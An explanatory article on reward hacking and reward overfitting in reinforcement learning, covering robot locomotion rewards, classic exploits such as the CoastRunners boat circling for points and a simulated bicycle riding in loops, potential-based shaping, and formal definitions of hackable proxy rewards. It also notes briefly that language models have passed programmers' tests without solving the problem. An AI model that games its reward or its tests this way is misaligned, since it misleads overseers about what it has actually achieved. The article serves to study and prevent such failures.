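# Reward hacking and overfitting with hand-designed reward functions in reinforcement learning

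## What is a hand-designed reward function, and how is it made?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize a numerical score called the reward. Engineers use it to train walking robots, game-playing programs and language models. In robotics, a person usually writes the reward as a formula or a few dozen lines of code, then adjusts it until the trained behaviour looks right.

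A hand-designed reward function can cause two kinds of problems. The program may score highly without doing what the designer intended, which researchers call reward hacking. The result may also depend too closely on the setting in which the designer worked. For example, the reward function may work poorly with a different learning algorithm, or a robot trained to walk in a simulator may fall over on a real floor. Researchers call both the dependence on the algorithm and the dependence on the simulator overfitting, which causes some confusion.

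### Agent, environment and return

Solo12 is a lightweight four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) trained it in simulation to follow speed commands, using a set-up that has all the standard parts.

The agent is the robot's control program. The environment is everything the program acts on, including the robot's own body and the ground, and a physics simulator stands in for both during training. The agent receives the state a hundred times per simulated second. The state consists of the body's tilt and velocity, the joints' angles and speeds, a little recent history and the current command. The agent then outputs an action, which is twelve numbers that shift the joints' target angles. The policy, here a neural network, is the rule that maps states to actions. The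 simulator computes what happens next, and the reward function turns the outcome into one number.

The mathematical name for this arrangement is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

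$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Because rewards are summed, small repeated rewards can outweigh a larger single one. At this discount, a reward of 0.05 on every step forever adds up to 5, more than a single immediate reward of 3.

### The task metric and the training reward

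The designer of a walking robot might measure success by whether the robot crosses the room without falling, or by how closely it keeps to the commanded speed. This measure is called the task metric. A reward function that replaces it in training is called a proxy reward. The designer cares about the discounted sum of proxy rewards only as a means to better performance on the task metric.

Using the task metric directly as the reward, such as 1 for crossing the room and 0 otherwise, makes learning difficult because the reward is sparse, meaning it arrives only at rare events. An untrained policy twitches and falls, so every attempt scores 0 and the algorithm can't distinguish a slightly better fall from a slightly worse one. A dense reward gives some signal at most steps. *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (2023) compared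 the two in simulated two-legged walking. Runs with a dense term for forward velocity came close to the best reward after about 200,000 training steps, while runs with a sparse reward converged more slowly. The sparse reward for crossing the room would still be hard to misinterpret, and it would follow the advice in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook that a reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it.

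Reward shaping means adding reward terms that guide learning towards the goal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes its drawback as a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise and rewards that match the designer's intent. Every shaping term is a guess about how the robot should do the job, and the algorithm optimises that guess along with the rest of the reward.

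### A typical locomotion reward

Most rewards for walking are weighted sums. The version below is simplified, but its terms recur, with small differences, in the reward tables of Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and of *FT-WBC* (2026), a method for legged robots that carry an arm:

$$r_t = w_v\, e^{-\lVert v^{\text{cmd}} - v\rVert^2/0.25} \;-\; w_\tau \sum_j \tau_j^2 \;-\; w_a \sum_j (a_{j,t} - a_{j,t-1})^2 \;-\; w_c \sum_i (h^{\text{des}} - h_i)^2$$

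The first term rewards speed tracking. A robot moving at exactly the commanded velocity receives the full weight, but it receives only 37% if it is off by half a metre per second and under 2% if it is off by a full metre per second. The second term penalizes torque, the turning force at each joint. Raising its weight saves energy and reduces strain on the motors, but past some point the robot stops keeping up with its commands. The third term penalizes changes in the action from one step to the next. Too low a weight allows jittery motion, while too high a weight makes the robot slow to catch itself when it stumbles. The last term sets a target height for lifting the feet (6 cm for Solo12). The robot can walk on a flat simulated floor while barely lifting its feet, so designers add this term to get a gait that can cope with pebbles. If its weight is too high, the robot wastes effort on high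 steps.

The weights put quantities in different units on a common scale, which is why they look arbitrary. Rudin and colleagues give speed tracking a weight of 1 and torque a weight of 0.00002. If twelve joints each exert 20 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 4,800, and the weight reduces that to about 0.1.

Aractingi and colleagues measured one of these exchange rates. Their reward penalises electrical power loss instead of torque. They trained policies with different weights on this penalty and tested them in simulation at a commanded forward speed of 1.5 metres per second.

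| Weight on power loss | Average power (watts) | Speed error (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

They found weights of 3 to 4 attractive and report that training stopped producing good policies above 10. The numbers alone don't determine which row is best, because someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up to save a watt. That decision will be different for a robot with a short battery life than for one powered by a cable.

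Penalties that are too weak or too strong can produce the wrong behaviour. When Aractingi and colleagues trained on speed tracking alone, the robot tracked speed very well and ignored everything else. With all the penalties at full strength from the start, the robot could learn to stand still, since a motionless robot avoids several penalties at once. Their tracking term probably contributes, because its formula still gives 78% of the maximum tracking reward to a robot that stands still when commanded to walk forward at 0.5 metres per second. *RMA* (2021), which describes another method for training legged robots, reports the same problem. Both groups avoided it by starting with weak penalties and strengthening them during training, which meant they also had to design a schedule for the weights.

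Real reward functions have more than the four terms above. Rudin and colleagues use nine, and *Shape Your Body* (2026) uses 23, of which 19 are penalties.

### The design loop

Designers have no theory that tells them which weights to use, so they write a first guess, train a policy, watch what it does, change a term or a weight, and train again. Some researchers call this "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The practice is close to universal. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 92% of 24 practitioners had made their latest reward function by trial and error. The paper also cites a review of driving research in which every publication reviewed had used trial and error.

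Rudin and colleagues went through this loop with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. It always learned to trot, but it often dragged a leg or held its body at an odd height. The team fixed these faults by retuning the reward weights. When they moved to other robots, an older ANYmal needed no change to the reward, while the much lighter Unitree A1 needed smaller torque penalties, along with changes to its motor model and controller. The two-legged Cassie walked only after the team added a reward for standing on one foot.

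Each round of reward design requires a training run. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, cite rewards with as many as 16 terms and 11 distinct weights, and report that changing a single setting may require four more runs. Rudin and colleagues cut training for rough terrain to under 20 minutes, compared with 12 to 120 hours for the earlier walking policies they list. A designer can now usefully revise the reward and retrain many times in a day, but this also gives them many more chances to fit the reward to quirks of one simulator.

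Designers do much of the judging by eye. If a designer sees a leg dragging in a video and dislikes it, the dragging counts as a fault regardless of the return. So part of the task metric often exists only in the designer's head, and the reward is an attempt to write it down afterward.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the search for a reward a precise form. They defined the optimal reward function, for a given agent, as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness over a distribution of environments, where fitness is the measure that ultimately counts. They put this mostly in words. In the notation of later work such as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, with an expectation added for the averaging, it reads:

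$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(A_M(R))\big]$$

The learning algorithm A trains a policy, A_M(R), using a candidate reward R in the environment M, which for a robot is usually a simulator. The fitness function F, the task metric, scores that policy. The chosen reward is the candidate with the highest average score over the randomness in training and the environments of interest.

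The best reward function need not resemble the task metric. Singh and colleagues showed this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted the time steps on which the agent was not hungry. Water did not add to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, the best penalised being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) slightly more than being hungry alone (−0.01), and it beat every reward that responded only to hunger. The size of the thirst penalty mattered a good deal, because rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive produced agents that drank so much they ate too rarely.

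In the formula, the best R also depends on the algorithm A and the simulator M, so changing either one may change the best R. Much of the trouble with hand-designed rewards comes from this dependence. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, states that the choice of reward "entirely determines the behavior that is learned". That claim is too strong by the paper's own definitions, in which the policy also depends on the algorithm and the environment.

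A reward that works well with one algorithm can work badly with another. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, found this when training a simulated humanoid to walk. The existing reward produced a natural gait with PPO, the algorithm most roboticists use, but with their own faster algorithm, FastTD3, it produced a gait with abrupt arm movements, unusable on a real robot. After they strengthened the penalties, FastTD3 learned to walk smoothly. With the new reward, PPO trained slowly and produced a robot that walked too slowly to be useful. They compared the gaits by eye on one robot, so the result is weak evidence of how common the effect is.

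### Three different failures

A robot that misbehaves after training may do so for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ as well.

A hand-designed reward can specify the wrong behaviour. Suppose a designer gives a robot a reward of 0.05 for every step it stays upright and 3 for reaching the far wall, where the episode ends. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, standing still for ever has a discounted return of 5, and walking to the wall has a lower return however fast the robot goes, so the optimal policy never reaches the wall. A reward function is called invalid if its optimal policy is not optimal for the task metric. A better learning algorithm will find this unwanted optimum more reliably. Published benchmarks have related faults. For a standard humanoid walking task, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes simple scripted policies that hop along facing backwards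 or rock in place and still score about as well as trained ones.

A valid reward function can also suit only the conditions it was tuned in. Booth and colleagues call the combination of algorithm, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and environment a learning context. They call a reward function overfitted when it performs better than some alternative in the contexts where the designer tuned it, but worse than that alternative across a wider range of contexts. The humanoid rewards of Seo and colleagues fit the first part of this definition because each was better for its own algorithm, but two algorithms are too few to show that either reward performs worse across a wider range.

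A policy can also rely on errors in the simulator. It may score well on a sensible reward but fail on the physical robot because its gait needs frictionless joints. This difference in performance between simulation and hardware is called the sim-to-real gap. The model of Solo12 left out joint friction and had slightly wrong inertias. Real motors also differ from one another and change as their coils warm up. The Solo12 policies still walked on the real robot at the first attempt, after training with random noise in the sensor readings and controller settings.

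These failures can occur together, which makes them hard to separate. For example, a reward might penalize jerky actions too little. One algorithm finds a gait in which the feet vibrate rapidly and the body slides forward, because the simulated ground grips less than a real floor does. The reward is flawed because it ranks this gait above a walk. The result also depends on the learning context, since another algorithm might have settled on an ordinary trot under the same reward and never exposed the flaw. On a real floor, the robot shakes and goes nowhere. A designer who sees only the failure on the real floor may spend weeks improving the friction model when a larger penalty on jerky actions would have helped more.

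People use the word "overfitting" for both rewards and policies, which makes the diagnosis even harder. In an inner search, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to do well in a particular simulator. The policy overfits when it comes to depend on features that other environments lack. In an outer search, the designer adjusts the reward to get good results from a particular algorithm in that simulator. Booth and colleagues compare this outer search to ordinary machine learning, treating reward functions as hypotheses and learning contexts as data. By that comparison, a designer who has tuned a reward with one algorithm on one simulated robot has trained on a single data point.

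## How can an agent earn reward without doing the task?

A reward function can fail even in the one setting where its designer tuned it. The classic cases date from 1998 to 2020 and involve a simulated bicycle, boat, set of toy bricks and walking robot. Their learning algorithms are dated, but the faults lie in the reward functions, and such faults still occur. The humanoids that score well while hopping backwards were reported in 2026, and language models have learned to pass programmers' tests without solving the problem.

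### Rewards that never run out

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most players would say the goal is to finish the course quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) says the company added the game to an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect success in the race.

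The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than any boat can score by completing the course normally. The learning algorithm had successfully increased a score that was a poor measure of racing.

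Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small version of the problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A boat moves around a ring of tiles and receives 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The researchers measured performance separately, by the boat's net clockwise travel over a 100-step episode, which the agent never observes. A boat that repeatedly steps off an arrow tile and back on collects 3 points every second step but makes no net progress around the track.

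Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow, two deep learning algorithms of the time, for a million steps per run. Both learned to collect a high reward by moving back and forth between two tiles instead of sailing round the course. Leike and colleagues note that this earns the same reward as sailing laps, which makes the case a little different from CoastRunners. Moving between two tiles is presumably easier to discover than sailing laps, so a reward function can go wrong even when the exploit earns no more than the task.

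Irpan (2018) thought the lesson of the boat was "blindingly obvious" when the post came out, but later conceded in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that it was the most compelling example around. A reward of 1 for finishing the race under a given time, and 0 otherwise, would have removed the incentive to stay in the lagoon. But that reward would have been sparse, so the agent might have learned nothing.

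### Progress bonuses with no charge for going back

The designers of CoastRunners made the game for people, without a learning algorithm in mind. By contrast, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) added a reward to help an agent learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, a long way for a policy that at first could not keep the bicycle upright.

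In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving a bicycle towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle circled near the starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each circle the agent earned reward while it headed towards the goal and received no penalty while it headed back.

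Some twenty years later, newer algorithms steered the bicycle to the target with a single agent and no shaping, according to the review of earlier work in *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). So better algorithms have sometimes removed the need for the bonus. They wouldn't have made the original bonus safer, because riding in circles earned reward under it.

### A measurement that stands in badly for the goal

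In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a sparse reward for the finished stack, so they also rewarded intermediate stages, giving 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it.

A program can't detect a grasp directly and has to infer it from a measurement. In one version, the team calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. According to Irpan, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise by tipping the brick over without lifting it.

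Their published reward requires the brick to be at least 3 cm above the table, which they say the arm can achieve only by holding it. This fixes the flipping. But whether a measurement is good enough depends on everything the arm can physically do, and the designer usually finds out by watching the videos. The same team also found that rewards for reaching and grasping could produce a grip that was useless for stacking.

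The researchers had more success when they changed where episodes began. Even with the simplest reward, 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise, the arm learned the task in every run when episodes started at random points along successful attempts. This took a million simulated steps. But the successful attempts came from a controller the researchers had already trained.

### Ending an episode early, or dragging it out

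Many simulated tasks stop when the robot falls or leaves the permitted area, so the agent's choices affect how many rewards it receives as well as how large they are. The agent can increase its total reward by ending the episode early if most steps give negative rewards, or by prolonging it if most give positive ones.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested how a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step before a fall, affects a simulated two-legged walker. It trained policies with the TD3 algorithm using bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then scored them all without the bonus to compare them fairly. The default bonus of 1 did much better than either alternative. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it stood still.

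A rough calculation shows why a large bonus favours standing. Suppose walking earns 1 extra per step but carries a 1% risk of falling at each step, while standing is perfectly safe. With a discount factor of 0.99, these are the expected returns:

| Survival bonus per step | Standing still | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 5 | 500 | 302 |

With a bonus of 5, a robot that walks risks 500 points to gain one extra point per step. With a bonus of 1, walking and standing earn about the same in this made-up example, so a slightly clumsier robot would earn more by standing. The right bonus depends on how well the robot already walks, which changes during training.

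Irpan heard about the opposite failure from a coworker whose agent was learning to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode with no penalty. Negative rewards were plentiful inside the room and positive ones were hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave as fast as it could. Irpan calls the story second-hand and had no video of it, but simple arithmetic shows how leaving can earn more reward than reaching the goal. If each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives +10, an agent that needs 15 steps to reach the goal gets a total of −5, before discounting. An agent one step from the exit can leave with a total of −1.

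### Exploit or failed search?

Irpan also argues that agents get stuck in poor local optima much more often than they hack the reward. A local optimum is a behaviour that is better than similar ones but may not be the best available. His example is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner rewarded for its forward speed. In one run it flipped onto its back and learned to move forward in that position. Irpan guesses that falling forward earned a little reward early in training, flipping over earned a bit more, and by then getting up again was too hard to discover.

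The two problems look alike on video but need different fixes. If the intended behaviour would earn more reward than the agent's current behaviour, the learning algorithm has failed to find it, and the designer should look at exploration or starting positions. If the intended behaviour would earn less, the designer has to change the reward function.

Popov and colleagues report that a robot arm trained to stack bricks sometimes kept hold of its brick instead of stacking it, because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward. Under their published reward, holding the brick at the stacking site for a whole 150-step episode earns at most 75, while policies that reliably stack average over 100. If the arm was trained with that reward, training failed to find the behavior that earned more. But the team describes the problem as one they met while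 designing the reward, so the arm may equally have been trained with an earlier draft under which holding on earned more than stacking.

*Learning to Locomote* likewise describes falling forward and standing still as local minima. It doesn't report what a good walk would have earned with the bonus set to 5, so standing still could have been the true optimum at that setting.

### The loop, with numbers

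The bicycle's problem also occurs in a simple corridor, where an agent starts five steps from a goal. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step toward the goal, 0 for each step away, and 10 for reaching it, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99.

If the agent goes straight to the goal, it collects five progress rewards, and the 10 arrives with the fifth:

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^4 + 10 \times 0.99^4 \approx 4.9 + 9.6 = 14.5$$

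If it steps forward and back for ever, it collects 1 on every second step:

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50.3$$

After 33 steps, the loop has earned more reward than the direct route. Under the highest-return policy, the agent walks four steps towards the goal and then moves back and forth right next to it, for a return of about 51.7. A designer who saw this might well conclude that training had nearly worked and needed a few more hours.

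The obvious fix is to raise the arrival reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent will enter the goal once the arrival reward exceeds about 49. At 0.999 the threshold is about 499, because the agent gives more weight to later rewards from the endless loop. Lowering the discount factor also helps, because it reduces that weight. Below about 0.96, the direct route earns a higher discounted return than stepping back and forth at the start, even with the original arrival reward of 10. But engineers often treat the discount factor as a setting of the learning algorithm, so somebody could change it for unrelated reasons and bring the loop back.

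### Potential-based shaping

The general repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who traced several well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to a common cause. Their method starts from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

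$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the base reward, the reward that defines the task. The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back. The effect resembles height on a hill: however a walker wanders, a walk that ends where it began has no net climb.

The proof that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged takes only a few lines. Over an episode that never ends, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

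$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \big(\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. After n steps, all that remains is

$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first part shrinks to nothing as n grows. The agent has no say over its starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same constant:

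$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s_0)\big]$$

Adding the same number to every policy's return changes neither their order nor the gaps between them, so a policy within 0.1 of the best before shaping is still within 0.1 afterwards. Klassen also derives this result by subtracting Φ from both sides of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it.

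Let the base reward in the corridor be the 10 for arrival, and let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. The first step toward the goal now earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, close to the old bonus, and the step back earns −0.95. The table gives the discounted return of four behaviours under each reward.

| Behaviour, starting five steps away | Arrival reward only | With +1 per step nearer | With potential-based shaping |
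|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Step forward and back for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 5.0 |
| Walk up to the goal, then shuttle beside it | 0 | 51.7 | 5.0 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Each value in the last column is the value in the first column plus 5, where 5 is −Φ of the starting state. The agent still gets an immediate signal on each step but gains nothing overall by going in circles.

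Ng and colleagues also proved that any other transformation, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who doesn't know the environment therefore can't guarantee that such a transformation will preserve the optimal policy. But in this corridor, a penalty of 1 for each step away would do nearly as well, since it cuts the loop's return to about 0.5.

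The theorem allows any potential, but some help much more than others. Ng and colleagues suggested approximating the optimal value function, which is the best return obtainable from each state. In a grid world where moves succeeded 80% of the time, they divided the number of grid steps to the goal by 0.8 to estimate how long the trip would take. For a grid with numbered flags to collect in order, they based the estimate on the number of flags already collected. With the exact optimal value function as the potential, every correct action earns zero on average and every mistake earns less than zero, which makes learning very easy in principle, although a designer who already had that function wouldn't need to train an agent.

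### Where the guarantee stops

#### Episodes that end

The proof relies on the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishing, but it doesn't vanish when an episode stops after a fixed number of steps. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the shaped return of an episode of length H as the original return plus γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). The final state depends on the policy, so the agent can increase its shaped return by finishing in a state with high potential.

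Suppose the corridor also has a coin, worth a reward of 1, one step behind the agent, and the episode stops after four steps, too soon for the agent to reach the goal. Under the base reward, the agent does best by fetching the coin. Leaving the shaping on to the end of the episode changes the optimal policy, because fetching the coin and then walking towards the goal returns about 3.1, while ignoring the coin and walking towards the goal returns about 4.0.

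The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero whenever an episode ends. The two plans then return 6 and 5, and the coin is worth fetching again. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) shows that this also works when episodes end at different times. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a designer who uses a neural network to learn the potential has to impose the zero explicitly, because training does not guarantee it.

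*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, in exchange for faster learning. It considers tasks with no reward except at the goal. If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, every attempt that misses the goal has the same return, whether the agent stopped one step short or never moved. The method therefore allows the final potential to be non-zero.

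The requirement that the final potential be zero also explains why a survival bonus is never neutral shaping. At a discount factor of 0.99, a constant potential of −100 produces a bonus of 1 on every step. But when the robot falls over and the potential rises to zero, it would have to earn a reward of 100, which equals the discounted value of the bonuses it would collect by staying up forever. A designer would not reward a walking robot for falling over, so the bonus changes the task.

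#### Training that ends

The theorem describes the optimal policy but doesn't guarantee what a learner will reach in a limited time. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization*, made this limitation precise for algorithms that learn Q-values, which are estimates of the return that follows each action in each state. Given the same experience, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ. A good choice of Φ saves a lot of exploration, but a bad one can take a long time to unlearn.

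Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that initial Q-values can strongly affect how well shaping works. They gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential, which is the optimal value function. The agent converged quickly when all Q-values started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. At 1, the agent had to try every action before it could recognise a good one, and at −1 it settled on whichever poor action it happened to try early.

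In theory, adding a constant to the potential of every nonterminal state doesn't change the optimal policy, but in experiments it affected learning. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step, constants that lowered the shaped rewards or left them unchanged sped up learning, while constants that raised them left performance near zero. In Mountain Car, where the agent loses 1 per step until the car climbs out of a valley, raising the shaped rewards by 1 worked best. The right constant depended on the base reward and, in grid experiments, on the learner's initial Q-values. So even a shaping term proven to preserve the optimal policy can need retuning when the algorithm changes.

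In a grid with a reward of −1 per step, some runs using the constant that best suited the theory converged very quickly, but others never converged within the training budget. In those runs, the agent kept returning to an ordinary square where an earlier episode had run out of time. The final potential was zero and the potentials everywhere else were large and negative, so ending the episode there had produced a large one-off reward. With unlimited training, the agent would eventually have learned not to return to that square for the reward.

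Shaping can also penalise progress made in small steps. Müller and Kudenko show that when the potential is positive, an improvement smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential earns a negative reward. Suppose the potential is the number of metres a robot has walked, the robot moves at 1 metre per second, and its controller acts 100 times a second, so each step gains one centimetre. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward turns negative after the first metre, even though the robot is still walking as the designer intended. The negative rewards cancel over an infinite future, but a learner cannot learn this from its first few thousand steps.

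#### A base reward that is already wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy of the base reward, even when that policy is not what the designer wants. If the designer of the corridor keeps the old +1 bonus and adds the potential, going straight to the goal returns 19.5 and the loop returns 55.3, the same gap as before. In CoastRunners, a potential for progress along the course would have left the boat with the same incentive to circle in the lagoon.

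To benefit, the designer has to move the faulty term out of the base reward and rewrite it in potential form, which only works for terms that were meant as hints. Leike and colleagues note that the arrow rewards in their boat race are not potential-based. Putting them in that form would make going back and forth pointless, but if the potential depends only on the boat's position, a full lap ends on the tile where it began and earns nothing either. The designer would still have to write a base reward that rewards laps, for instance by tracking how far around the course the boat has gone.

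### A test on a simulated humanoid

Researchers have mostly tested potential-based shaping on grids and other small problems, where they usually report faster learning. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested it on a more realistic problem, teaching a simulated MIT Humanoid to run. They locked the robot's arms and used PPO to train a policy for its ten leg joints.

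Their baseline reward function rewarded matching commanded speeds and turning rates, penalised jerky or strenuous movement, and subtracted 100 for a fall. They tuned its weights until the robot ran reasonably well, then fixed them. They then took three common shaping terms: keep the body upright, keep it 0.6 metres off the ground, and keep the legs symmetrical and pointing forwards. One version used these terms directly, rewarding good posture at every step, while the other used the same formulas as potentials, rewarding only changes in posture. They trained ten policies with each version and ten with the baseline alone, and compared all thirty on the baseline reward.

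All three groups reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training, or about half an hour. The potential-based group learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher, a difference that Jeon and colleagues call marginal. Its runs were more consistent, with a variance of 0.95 in the final reward, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the baseline.

The gaits differed more than the scores did. With the baseline reward alone, the robot ran with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. According to the team, the robot adopted this stance early in training because it helped prevent falls, and then kept it. Both kinds of shaping corrected the gait. Direct shaping also held the body at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the potential-based policies ran taller, at 0.639 metres. The team had picked the target by hand, and the robot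 earned more baseline reward when it was free to depart from it.

Direct and potential-based shaping differed most clearly when the weight of each shaping term was varied from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Direct shaping was sensitive to these weights. A heavy weight on staying upright was especially damaging, because a running body naturally leans and sways. With potential-based shaping, the policies performed about as well across a much wider range of weights. This robustness helps someone tuning a reward with a dozen terms more than slightly faster training would.

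However, the experiment did not use potential-based shaping in its exact form. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting the potential made training unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping formula while the learning algorithm kept its discount factor of 0.99. They acknowledge that this technically sacrifices the guarantee. The size of the departure is easy to work out:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\,0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\,\big] + 0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

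The part in square brackets is proper potential-based shaping. The remainder is ordinary direct shaping at 1% of the weight. This distortion is small at the tuned weights, but it grows to 10% of the tuned weight at the top of the tested range.

The comparison of weights may also make the potential-based version look better than it is. Posture changes very little in a hundredth of a second, so most of the potential-based rewards are tiny, and even multiplied by ten they may be small next to the reward for speed. Jeon and colleagues note that the length of the control step affects the size of these terms and leave the question to future work. But the terms can't have been negligible at their tuned weights, because they straightened the robot's legs.

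## When does maximising a proxy reward harm the real task?

Designers usually discover a fault in a reward by watching an agent exploit it, but they would rather know in advance whether a proxy is safe to maximise. Since 2022, several groups have formalised that question, and they disagree about how strict the standard for safety should be.

All of them compare the proxy with a "true reward", a reward function whose return is the task metric. Designers usually can't write down the true reward; if they could, they would train on it. But a theorist can assume that one exists, and an experimenter can build one and hide it from the agent.

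### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form an unhackable pair if no change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. The proxy in such a pair may still give two policies the same return when their true returns differ.

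In a simplified version of their example, a household robot has time to clean one room a day. Cleaning the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning the attic is worth 1 and idling is worth 0. The designer ignores the difference between the rooms and gives a reward of 1 for cleaning either.

| Policy | Proxy reward per day | True reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Idle every day | 0 | 0 |
| Attic every day | 1 | 1 |
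| Kitchen every day | 1 | 3 |
| Kitchen on 80% of days, otherwise idle | 0.8 | 2.4 |

If the robot has to do the same thing every day, it can only follow the top three policies, and no switch between them raises one reward while lowering the other. If it can randomise, it can also follow the policy in the bottom row. Switching from that policy to cleaning the attic every day raises the proxy reward from 0.8 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2.4 to 1. The two rewards are therefore hackable only when the robot can randomise.

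### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The reason is that return is linear in how often a policy does each thing. If F(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

For the robot, these visit counts are the shares of days it spends in the attic and the kitchen, so each policy is a point on a graph with one share on each axis. All policies with the same true return lie on a straight line, and so do all policies with the same proxy return.

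If a policy can change slightly in every direction, each return is constant along a line through that policy. If the two lines cross, they divide the surrounding policies into four wedges. Both returns rise in one wedge and fall in the opposite one. In the other two, one return rises while the other falls, so a small step into either shows that the pair of rewards is hackable. If the lines coincide instead, the rewards rank all policies in the same order when they increase towards the same side, and in opposite orders when they increase towards opposite sides.

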